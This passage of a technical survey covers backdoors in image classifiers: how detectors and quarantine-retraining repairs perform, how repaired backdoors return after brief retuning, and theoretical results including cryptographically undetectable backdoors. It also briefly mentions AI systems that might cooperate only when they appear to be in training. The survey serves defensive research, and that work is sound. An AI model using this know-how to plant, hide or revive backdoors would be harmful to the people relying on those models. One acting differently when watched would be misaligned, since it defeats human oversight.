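| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.31; 99.01 | 50.96; 2.12 | 50.12; 2.11 |

On VGG19, TeCo does no better than chance at distinguishing triggered images from ordinary ones. The same pruning method that nearly eliminated the backdoors after DDP left five of the seven attacks succeeding more than 83% of the time after TeCo. The other two were an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, which succeeded 20.30% of the time, and WaNet, which warps the picture slightly and succeeded 1.38% of the time. It isn't clear why WaNet's backdoor disappeared without a working detector.

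Clean accuracy on VGG19 was almost identical after the failed repair (87.45%) and the successful one (87.57%), so an operator without the trigger could not use it to tell whether a repair had worked.

Guan and colleagues also replaced the detector with random selection on PreAct-ResNet18. Random selection has a quarantine precision of about 10% when one image in ten has the trigger. Pruning then left an average ASR of 65.23%, much higher than with good detection, and lowered clean accuracy further, to 83.73%. In another control, they kept DDP but chose units by activity instead of Shapley value, which left an average ASR of 16.37%. Both replacements weakened the repair, but replacing the detector did far more harm.

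The advantage over earlier repairs is less certain. Guan and colleagues gave fine-pruning 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10, and it still left an average ASR of 66.09% on PreAct-ResNet18. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes units sensitive to adversarial changes, left 12.65%. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports the reverse order on CIFAR-10, with 19.57% for fine-pruning and 49.34% for ANP. Rankings of repair methods seem to depend heavily on the attacks and settings. The comparison between TeCo and DDP is sounder because both were tested on the same attacks and networks and were followed by the same kind of pruning.

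The repair lowers clean accuracy more when attacks are rare. When only 1% of images carried the trigger, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and ran both detectors on them. The average ASR on PreAct-ResNet18 fell to 5.70%, but clean accuracy fell by 7.81 points to 84.50%, compared with a loss of under three points when 10% of images had the trigger. They don't report this test for VGG19, where one of the two detectors would have contributed nothing.

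The main experiments also favored the defender by flagging six or ten images, close to the number of triggered images in the batch, which an operator wouldn't know in service. The method does seem to tolerate some mismatch, since the average ASR on VGG19 was 2.79% with only five triggered images among 100.

### Blending images to expose a trigger

CoDefend, a defence for small devices in industrial networks, keeps NNoculation's repair and changes the detector. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks*, wanted a detector that would work without first training a second network. They chose STRIP, which blends each incoming image with many clean ones and measures how unsure the network is about the blends:

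H = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( − Σⱼ yᵢⱼ · log₂ yᵢⱼ )

N is the number of blends, 100 in their experiments, and yᵢⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j for blend i. The average entropy H is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Blending a photograph of a truck with each of 100 other pictures usually produces a high H. If the photograph contains a trigger that survives blending, the network still gives the attacker's class a high probability, so H is low.

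The device quarantines low-entropy images and sends them to a nearby server. The server trains a CycleGAN to add the trigger to clean images, then retrains the classifier. Sorting 1,000 images took less than 90 seconds on an ordinary PC. NNoculation needs more than ten minutes to train its second network.

Across six combinations of trigger and dataset, STRIP wrongly flagged 0.1% to 1.6% of ordinary images and missed at most 1.2% of triggered ones. Half the test images had the trigger, so almost any quarantine would have high precision. If 1% of traffic had the trigger, the same error rates would give a precision of about 38% in the worst case and 73% for one of the CIFAR-10 triggers. Both figures are well above the 15% estimated earlier for NNoculation's sunglasses network, though the datasets differ.

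The repair reduced the ASR from 100% to between 1.66% and 3.47%, and no network lost more than 1.11 points of clean accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 trigger, Liu, Chen and colleagues report a final ASR of 2.53% for CoDefend and 9.31% for NNoculation. They list CoDefend's clean accuracy as 88.27% in this comparison, but that was its accuracy before the repair. After the repair it was 87.18%, slightly below NNoculation's 87.52%. Better detection is a plausible reason for CoDefend's lower ASR, since both systems learn the trigger with a CycleGAN, but a comparison on a single trigger isn't enough to confirm this.

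Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP works less well when a trigger affects only images from certain classes. Blending such an image with pictures from other classes can probably switch the backdoor off, so the entropy looks normal. The image would then never enter the quarantine, and the server would have nothing to learn the trigger from.

### Retraining the filter and leaving the network alone

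*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Sarmadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RAID, for "Removing Adversarial backdoors by Iterative Demarcation". Despite the name, RAID retrains only its detector and leaves the backdoor in the network.

RAID starts with two rough detectors, which the defender trains on a small set of clean images. The first is a replacement for the network's last layer, and it flags an image when the new layer's prediction differs from the original layer's. The second flags images whose internal features are unlike those of clean images. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues had already built a defence from these two detectors in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020).

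The rough detectors raise too many false alarms to screen traffic directly. On a face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger, rejecting every input that either detector flagged would have cut clean accuracy from 97.83% to 55.26%. RAID therefore stores the flagged inputs and uses an anomaly detector to select those most likely to have a trigger. It then trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, to separate the selected inputs from clean ones. This classifier screens the live traffic and can be retrained in less than a second, so the defender can update it often.

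In most of the tests, half the incoming images had a trigger. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.3% to 38.4%, 11.35%, 3.38% and 1.15% after successive updates. The trained filter can also become much better than the detectors that supplied its examples. When the trigger was a photo filter, the two rough detectors together would have let 45.65% of attacks succeed, but after four updates the trained filter let through only 4.61%.

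Quarantine precision matters a lot when the retrained part is a filter. Fu and colleagues skipped the selection step and trained a filter on every flagged input, including false alarms. On a CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy with the filter in place dropped from 88.6% to 56.63%, because the filter had learned to reject ordinary images. With the selection step, accuracy stayed at 88.6%.

They also tested triggers that the attacker hadn't yet used. The test used a face-recognition network with three triggers, each aimed at a different person. All figures are attack success rates after four updates.

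| Triggers used so far | Lipstick | Eyebrow highlighter | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 91.10% | 100% |
| Lipstick | 2.77% | 89.88% | 99.65% |
| Lipstick and eyebrow highlighter | 2.84% | 0.99% | 95.82% |
| All three | 3.21% | 0.94% | 0% |

After the filter had learned two triggers, the third still worked almost every time. It helped only a little when all three triggers in a network had the same target person. In that case, learning the lipstick trigger lowered the eyebrow highlighter's ASR to 64.36% but left the sunglasses' ASR at 100%.

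NNoculation did better in a similar test, with an ASR of 6.67% for the unused sunglasses trigger. This was mostly because its first repair, which has no equivalent in RAID, had already weakened the backdoor.

RAID recovers quickly. Fu and colleagues point out that a new trigger works only until the next update, and a defender can make that interval much shorter than the hours NNoculation needs. But anyone who copies the network without RAID's filter also copies a working backdoor.

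### Cleaning the training set

A defender who has the original training data can look for the trigger there. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who slips bad examples into a training set but doesn't control the training. The defender can then quarantine training examples before anyone attacks the deployed network.

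Their method trains a network on the suspect data and records the activity of its last hidden layer for each example. It then splits each class into two clusters based on this activity. The network may give the same label to a stop sign with a note on it and a real speed-limit sign, but it uses different features to reach that label. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated triggered images from legitimate ones with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.61%.

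The method always produces two clusters, even in a class that nobody has tampered with. To check whether a cluster is malicious, the defender trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the excluded examples. The new network usually gives legitimate examples the label they already had and triggered examples the label of the class they came from, so the defender can also use its output to relabel the triggered ones.

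The defender then continues training the original network on the relabelled examples. This is close to exact purification, since the images carry the real trigger and now have correct labels. For a digit classifier trained on data that was 33% poisoned, the error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35% per digit to at most 1.6%. Training converged after 14 passes over the repaired examples, compared with 80 passes over the full data when Chen and colleagues retrained from scratch.

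The result shows how well retraining can work when detection and labels are both nearly perfect, at least against the trigger the defender has found. But most buyers of a finished network can't use the method, because they never see its training data. Zhao and Wressnegger also question whether defences during training need such a clean separation. Some recent triggers blend into an image's normal features, which makes the two groups hard to separate. Their method, A-ABL, relaxes this requirement by defending against backdoors and adversarial examples together.

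### Newer methods, and repair without captured attacks

Captured triggers may matter less than NNoculation's results suggest, since Fu and colleagues describe another repair that uses none. For each class, they train a small network, which they call an attacker imitator, to alter clean images as little as possible while making the suspect classifier assign them to that class. A class whose imitator succeeds unusually often is probably the attacker's target. Retraining the classifier on that imitator's images, with their correct labels, weakens the backdoor.

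On a sunglasses network much like NNoculation's, this reduced the ASR from 98.53% to 0% and left clean accuracy at 94.4%. NNoculation also reached 0% on its version of the network, but with clean accuracy at 92.03% and only after attacks had begun. The imitator's images didn't reproduce the real sunglasses, but an inexact copy was enough, as it was with some of Neural Cleanse's estimates. The evidence covers only four networks, each with a single target class. The defender also has to train an imitator for every class, or 1,283 for the face-recognition network.

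Recent detectors have become more accurate. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy soon forgets how to classify ordinary images but still responds to the trigger. A second copy, fine-tuned with correct labels, keeps its normal abilities and loses some of the backdoor. When the original network gives an answer ỹ for image x, the detector compares how much confidence the two copies have in that answer:

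score = (second copy's confidence in ỹ) / (first copy's confidence in ỹ)

A low score suggests that an image contains a trigger. On CIFAR-10, flagging low-scoring images caught more than 97% of those with WaNet triggers and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images. If one image in a hundred had the trigger, about half of the quarantined images would be real attacks.

Xie and colleagues note that the second copy can come from any existing repair method, so a better repair could improve the detector. But they use the detector only to reject inputs and don't retrain the network on the rejected inputs.

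Methods from 2025 focus more on a trigger's effect inside the network than on its appearance. *Efficient Method for Robust Backdoor Detection and Removal in Feature Space* (Vrsnak, Subasic and Loncaric, 2025) combines detection and removal but works from clean data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* tries to recover the changes a trigger causes in the network's internal activity. Against the original BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 10.88%, compared with 100% for fine-pruning. Neither method appears to use a quarantine of live attacks, so it remains untested whether the newer detectors would make NNoculation's retraining or Guan and colleagues' pruning more reliable.

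## Experiments that look for the backdoor after repair

Researchers judged nearly all the repairs described so far by the attack success rate (ASR) after repair. ASR measures only the network's outputs, not how the network computes them.

In a face-recognition network with a sunglasses backdoor, some units respond to the sunglasses, and later units turn that response into the name of the attacker's target. A thorough repair would change both groups of units, while a shallow one might only weaken the connection between them. The attack success rate could be 0% in either case, and testing the network on more pictures of people in sunglasses wouldn't show which repair had taken place.

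The difference matters when someone retrains the network, which happens in a quarantine loop each time it catches new inputs. If a few pictures of people in sunglasses get into the training data with the attacker's label, a small change may be enough to restore the backdoor in a network that still has most of it.

### The retuning test

Min and colleagues measured how easily backdoors return in this way. They planted backdoors in image classifiers, repaired them with five published methods, and ran the retuning test on each. For CIFAR-10, the test was five passes over 1,000 images. One to ten of these carried the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were ordinary images that kept clean accuracy from falling.

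The test has to use few triggered images because a clean network can also learn a backdoor from enough examples. Ten images with the BadNets patch would have raised a clean network's ASR considerably, so Min and colleagues used five. A tester has to find a suitable number for each trigger, and the result means little without a clean network for comparison.

The experiments used four backdoors. One trigger was a small patch, one was a noise pattern blended into the whole image, and one was an invisible pattern that differed from image to image. In the fourth attack, the poisoned training images kept their correct labels. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across the four backdoors for one network design, ResNet-18, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

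| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.72% | 2.73% |
| Exact purification | 1.34% | 2.22% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 1.48% | 83.90% |
| FT-SAM, a form of retraining on clean images | 3.02% | 87.26% |
| BTI-DBF, retraining on reconstructed triggers | 1.55% | 92.09% |
| Feature shift tuning (FST) | 0.66% | 93.94% |
| I-BAU, retraining against computed perturbations | 2.88% | 98.32% |

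FST had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the repairs beforehand and one of the highest afterwards. Across Min and colleagues' experiments, the ASR that returned averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, which were among the best repairs by the usual measures.

Several of the same researchers had designed FST. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that ordinary retraining on clean images left an average ASR of 74.36% when attackers had poisoned 1% or less of the training data. At such low rates, the network's internal responses to triggered images were mixed up with its responses to ordinary images of the target class. FST therefore replaces the last layer's weights with random ones and trains the whole network to minimise

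classification error + α · ⟨w, w_orig⟩

Here w stands for the new last-layer weights and w_orig for the old ones. The product ⟨w, w_orig⟩ is large when the two point in the same direction, so the penalty, weighted by α, pushes the new layer away from the old one. FST was judged by clean accuracy and ASR, neither of which measures how quickly the backdoor could return.

Not every repaired network regained its backdoor, and whether a method passes this test can evidently depend on the backdoor. On a larger network, ResNet-50, I-BAU's ASR rose only to 17.94% for the patch and 23.73% for the attack with correct labels. When attackers poisoned 1% of the training data with the blended pattern, ANP's ASR after retuning was 0.82%, lower than the clean network's 2.77%.

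Exact purification consistently passed the retuning test. Min and colleagues put the real trigger on 10% of the retraining images, kept the true labels, and trained for 20 epochs. After retuning, the average ASR was slightly lower than that of the network that had never had a backdoor. This might mean that the repair had removed the backdoor, or that the network had been trained so heavily to ignore this trigger that a few contrary examples couldn't undo it. The test can't distinguish the two. Either would be good protection against that trigger, but not necessarily against another one in the same network.

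Small numbers of poisoned samples have also restored backdoors in other kinds of repaired model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), one pass of training on five poisoned examples raised the ASR of a repaired language-model adapter (a small set of added weights) from 0% to 100%. The same training left the base model at 0%.

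### The path back to the backdoored network

To explain why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, a way of comparing two networks by testing the networks that lie between them. If W₀ stands for the backdoored weights and W₁ for the repaired ones, each point on the straight line between them is a network with weights

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The interpolated network is the backdoored one at t = 0 and the repaired one at t = 1. At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two networks' weights. Two networks are linearly connected if there is no error barrier along the line between them.

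On ordinary images there was almost no barrier, so every network along the line classified them about equally well. This helps explain why clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a backdoor has gone. With most repairs, the ASR on triggered images had climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored share passed about 80%.

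Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs stop too early. Once retraining has lowered the ASR, it changes the network little, so the network stays close to its backdoored state. Exact purification moves the network much further away along this line, so brief retuning doesn't restore the backdoor. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because retuning needn't follow a straight line.

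### Path-aware minimization

Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), tests the explanation by forcing the network further along the path. PAM starts with images carrying reconstructed triggers from BTI-DBF, mixes them with clean images, and gives all of them correct labels. Before each training step, it moves the current weights W a short distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights W₀, and works out there how the weights should change:

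d = (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

W ← W − η · ∇L(W + ρ · d)

L is the error on the training images, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. The temporary move backwards helps because a network with a low ASR makes few errors on triggered images, so training on them corrects it very little. Closer to W₀, the backdoor is more active and the errors are larger, which produces a stronger correction that PAM then applies to the current weights.

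The table gives averages for ResNet-18 networks with 5% of the training data poisoned. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retuning | ASR after exact purification and retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.57 | 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.83 | 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
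| Tiny-ImageNet | 73.10 | 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 0.88 |

The most informative comparison is with BTI-DBF, which supplied the reconstructed triggers. After retuning on CIFAR-10, the ASR returned to 92.09% in networks repaired with BTI-DBF's own retraining, but only to 4.55% in those repaired with PAM. Combining BTI-DBF with FT-SAM didn't help, as the ASR after retuning averaged 96.53%. An inexact copy of the trigger can therefore support a lasting repair if the retraining goes far enough.

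On Tiny-ImageNet, PAM lowered clean accuracy by nearly five points, and the invisible trigger still reached an ASR of 14.26% after retuning. The defender also has to choose ρ without being able to measure ASR. For the blended pattern on CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the ASR after retuning from 33.29% to 2.69%, while clean accuracy after repair fell only from 94.03% to 93.34%. Min and colleagues suggest making ρ as large as possible while keeping clean accuracy above a chosen limit, such as 92%.

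*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later tested a wider range of triggers. It reports that PAM resisted reactivation of BadNets and WaNet backdoors but not of three others, including one whose trigger is a faint wave pattern. The study also introduces a method, BI-BAU, with an average ASR of 12.48% after reactivation, or about one successful attack in eight. That is much lower than most repairs achieved, but the result comes from the method's own designers.

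### What a quarantine can supply

Exact purification is the ideal case of retraining on caught inputs. Real quarantines have lower precision and worse labels. NNoculation retrains on copies of the trigger generated by a CycleGAN rather than on the caught inputs themselves, while the test-time defence of Guan and colleagues prunes the network without retraining it.

No published study appears to have run the retuning test on either of them. Of the methods that Min and colleagues tested, the most similar are BTI-DBF, which also retrains on copies of a trigger, and ANP, which also prunes. Both did badly. NNoculation's final ASR, below 4% on every network, doesn't show that it would pass the test, because BTI-DBF had an average ASR of 1.55% before its networks relearned the backdoor.

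NNoculation could still do better than BTI-DBF because it learns the trigger from real attacks, while BTI-DBF has to infer it from the network alone. NNoculation's high learning rate also moves the weights further from the attacker's values, though FST shows that moving some of them away isn't always enough. Running the retuning test on NNoculation's repaired networks, and on a clean network for comparison, would take only a few passes over a small set of images.

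Quarantine precision may matter less than correct labels if the defender retrains directly on the caught images. In exact purification, only one retraining image in ten had the trigger. A quarantine with 10% precision would have the same proportion, and once a person has labelled everything in it, the false alarms are ordinary, correctly labelled images. A traffic-sign operator could probably do this labelling. But a 200-image quarantine with 10% precision has only 20 triggered images, perhaps all of the same two or three signs, whereas Min and colleagues could add the trigger to as many different images as they liked.

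Wrong labels are more dangerous. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one to ten triggered images with the attacker's label among 1,000 images were enough to restore most of the backdoors. A later round of the quarantine loop could easily include that many if the operator relied on the network's own labels. Correctly labelled triggered images in the same batch would presumably counteract some of the damage, but the retuning test doesn't measure how much.

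### Measuring what remains inside

The retuning test measures how fast a network relearns the backdoor, which is indirect evidence of how much of it remains. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) compares networks' internal activity directly, using a "backdoor existence coefficient" that shows whether a repaired network responds to triggered images more like the original backdoored network or more like a clean one.

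They first find the units in each layer of the backdoored network whose responses change most when an image gains the trigger. They then run the same triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean networks, and record the activity of those units in each. A standard measure called centered kernel alignment gives the similarity S between two networks' activity in a layer, with 1 meaning identical patterns. The coefficient averages the results over N layers:

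coefficient = (1/N) · Σ [S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S(clean, backdoored)]

Subtracting the clean network's similarity is necessary because any two networks trained on the same kind of images respond somewhat alike. A coefficient of 0 matches the clean network and 1 matches the backdoored one. Suppose that in one layer the clean network's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.4 and the repaired network's is 0.7. That layer contributes (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5, so the repaired network is halfway between clean and backdoored in that layer.

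Zhu and colleagues applied this to six repair methods and seven backdoors, and found that the coefficient often remained high after the ASR had fallen almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, FST left a lower average ASR (2.40%) than FT-SAM (4.35%) or I-BAU (6.80%), but a notably higher coefficient. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by resetting a layer, while FT-SAM and I-BAU train in a way that resembles adversarial training. This is consistent with FST's poor result in the retuning test, because a network that still responds internally to the trigger only has to relearn the last connection.

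The two kinds of test sometimes disagree. I-BAU and FT-SAM have relatively low coefficients, but their networks returned to average ASRs of 98.32% and 87.26% after retuning. The experiments used different network designs and only partly overlapping sets of backdoors, which may explain some of the disagreement. It seems more likely that a modest remnant of the backdoor is enough for a network to relearn it quickly. If so, a lower coefficient doesn't reliably indicate a lasting repair.

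A high coefficient doesn't prove danger either, because a network could respond strongly to sunglasses in its middle layers and still name the right person. Exact purification would have been a useful check on this, but it wasn't among Zhu and colleagues' six methods. An operator couldn't calculate the coefficient anyway, because it requires triggered images and a clean network of the same design. An operator who had that clean network could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one.

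Both groups also describe attacks that revive backdoors without changing the repaired network. The attack by Zhu and colleagues had an average success rate of 79.31% on repaired networks, but it also reached 61.72% on clean ones, so much of its success doesn't depend on a leftover backdoor. Some designers of new repairs now report this kind of check on their own methods. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found that reactivation after its own repair succeeded less than 50% of the time in half of the scenarios tested.

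### Damage that average accuracy hides

Clean accuracy has a similar weakness to ASR, because an average can stay level while a repair ruins the network's performance on a few classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, each with three backdoors: BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware, whose trigger varies with the image. They applied six repair methods three times each, giving the defender 5% of the training data as clean images.

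For every repair, they considered several settings, kept those with an ASR of 10% or less, and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. Only then did they compare each class before and after the repair. The loss for class c is

loss(c) = max(0, accuracy on c before − accuracy on c after)

If a test set has 100 equally common classes, a 52-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers the average by only 0.52 points, and gains in other classes can offset that. The table gives some of the results, with changes and losses in percentage points.

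| Repair | Backdoor and images | ASR after repair | Change in clean accuracy | Largest loss in any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.57 |
| Retraining on clean images | WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 8.99% | +1.98 | 9.00 |
| D3 | Input-Aware, CIFAR-100 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 25.00 |
| I-BAU | Input-Aware, traffic signs | 0.85% | +0.69 | 25.19 |
| ANP | BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 5.73% | −1.91 | 52.00 |

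The D3 repair did well on the two usual measures, with almost no successful attacks and slightly better clean accuracy, but one class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of the three repetitions. D3 drives the network's weights away from their backdoored values. PAM also moves the network away from its backdoored state, so it would be worth checking for the same damage, but Song and colleagues didn't include PAM.

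Some of these losses are probably ordinary variation. Any retraining makes a network better on some classes and worse on others, and the worst of 100 classes will always show a loss that looks large. Plain retraining on clean images gives a rough estimate of this effect. Its largest class losses on CIFAR-100 were 9.00 points for WaNet and 13.67 for BadNets, so the 25 points for D3 and the 52 for ANP are too large to dismiss as ordinary variation.

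In all three repetitions with ANP, the class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target. This makes the fall in ASR harder to interpret, because a network that is generally less likely to predict the target class will have a lower ASR whether or not the backdoor remains, and it will also misclassify genuine members of that class.

An operator can't watch only the target class, though. In 36 of the 48 combinations of images, backdoor and repair that Song and colleagues report, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes. For each pair of repair methods, Song and colleagues listed the classes that each method damaged most. Of all the classes listed for a pair, a median of 22% appeared on both lists.

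NNoculation's loss of 5.86 points on the sunglasses network is also an average, here over 1,283 people. If each person has the same number of test pictures, a repair that made the network misidentify one person in every picture would lower average accuracy by less than 0.08 points. The defender could check each person separately, but with only nine validation pictures per person, a single mistake changes that person's accuracy by 11 points.

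## What theory says about detection and retraining

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, while experiments cover only the networks, triggers and repairs that researchers test. But the proof depends on assumptions that a working quarantine loop doesn't always meet.

### Detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an adversarial example is nearly equivalent to classifying it correctly if computing time doesn't matter. Researchers have often treated detection as the easier task.

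He considers a detector that either classifies an input or rejects it. The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects each altered image within ε of x. Distance can be measured in any way that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

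Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that always gives an answer. If the detector accepts an altered image x̂, the classifier returns the detector's answer. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that image.

Suppose an attacker made x̂ by moving x a distance of at most ε/2. The search can't fail, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may return some other image x′, but x′ can't be far from x:

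d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to distance ε and accepted x′, so its answer for x′ must be right. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

An exhaustive search of this kind would take far too long for a neural network, but the theorem is still useful for judging published claims. Tramèr looked at 14 detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them, if correct, would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers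 had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

A quarantine operator should therefore be sceptical of any detector that seems to solve adversarial examples. Even a real breakthrough might quarantine mostly ordinary images. A detector with 90% robust accuracy could wrongly reject as many as 10% of ordinary images. If one image in a hundred were an attack, only about 9% of the quarantined images would then be attacks, even if the detector caught every attack.

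Tramèr's construction also suggests that the operator could label a caught adversarial example by finding a nearby image that the detector accepts and copying its label. A search that takes hours is less of a problem here, since nobody is waiting for an answer. But an attacker would also look for an accepted image near a rejected one to try to get past the detector. If the detector isn't robust, the operator's search could easily return an accepted image with the wrong label.

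The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches such as stickers or sunglasses. People usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it changes, and Tramèr points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality, which the theorem requires.

### Could the detector have improved training instead?

There is also a simpler, informal argument against relying on a detector. If the detector can recognise the network's mistakes, the developer could have used it during training to correct them. The remaining mistakes would be ones it can't recognise, so running it after deployment would achieve little.

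The argument assumes that, before deployment, the developer had both the detector and some inputs that fool the network. This assumption is reasonable for adversarial examples, because a developer can compute as many as they like, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. It is wrong for backdoors, because the buyer of a sabotaged network has no pictures with the trigger until an attacker uses it. The argument also fails when an attack can be detected only after the network has responded, such as when an operator recognises a jailbreak only from the answer it produced.

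Tramèr's theorem is also compatible with learning from new data. His construction uses no extra training examples, so it compares detection with classification for a fixed amount of data. He cites growing evidence that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the best classifier he cites reached about 79% on new images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

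An adversarial example caught in deployment consists of a new photograph and an alteration that the developer could have computed. Most of its value for training probably comes from the photograph, and an ordinary photograph with a reliable label would be about as useful. A caught trigger is more valuable because the defender had no other way to get it.

### A game of spotting the trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a trigger at run time. It describes the problem as a game in which the trigger is one complete input, not a pattern such as a pair of sunglasses.

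The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which outputs 0 or 1, from some class of functions. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution. Knowing x*, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. f* must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must determine which. The defender can examine the function in full and see its outputs on further random inputs.

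Defence would be impossible if the attacker could pick the trigger first. The attacker could start with a function that already gave an odd answer on x* and make f* by removing the oddity, and the defender couldn't tell this from a case where the attacker had added it.

If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best chance of winning is

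max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in d.

The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function's answers, and trains a new function on them. The sample is small enough that it has at most a one in five chance of including an input affected by the backdoor, so the backdoor usually doesn't affect the copy. The defender makes many copies from fresh samples and takes their majority vote on the suspicious input. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

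Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and d is 1,000. Each copy then learns from about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time, by the bound in the proof. If d were a million, as it can be for a neural network with millions of weights, the bound would guarantee nothing. The bound couldn't be much better, because an attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in any combination and change the answer on just one. The other answers then reveal nothing about the change.

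This strategy is close to NNoculation's, which detects the trigger when two networks disagree, although NNoculation's second network learns from correct labels. Since there are only two possible answers, a defender who spots the trigger also learns what f would have answered, and could retrain on that label. But the trigger must be rare in the inputs the copies learn from. In most of NNoculation's experiments, one image in five carried the trigger, and copies trained on that traffic with the suspect network's answers would have learned the backdoor too.

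The general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in a practical amount of time. If a computer can learn a class of functions efficiently, it can also defend that class efficiently with the same relearning method. Defence is sometimes much easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input before giving an answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a change that affects very few of them must involve a long series of tests in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender only has to check whether the tree applied unusually many tests to the given input.

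For general computer programs of moderate size, modelled as circuits, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker's original function uses a secret key to compute random-looking answers. To make the altered function f*, the attacker removes the part of the key needed to compute the answer at the input x* and hard-codes the opposite answer. Without the full key, the right and wrong answers at x* look equally random. The attacker also obfuscates the program to hide that it treats x* differently. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing.

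Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though it might obfuscate a network in a looser sense. They are mainly interested in AI systems that might learn to cooperate only when they appear to be in training. They doubt that relearning would help with such systems, because a similar learning process would have created the problem, and nothing guarantees that the trigger is random.

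### Undetectable backdoors

Christiano and colleagues study detection at run time because inspecting a network beforehand can fail completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), using two constructions that have nearly opposite consequences for a quarantine.

One of them uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the secret key can't sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The attacker adds a signature checker to a classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Someone who can only query the classifier has no efficient way to find an input that triggers the override.

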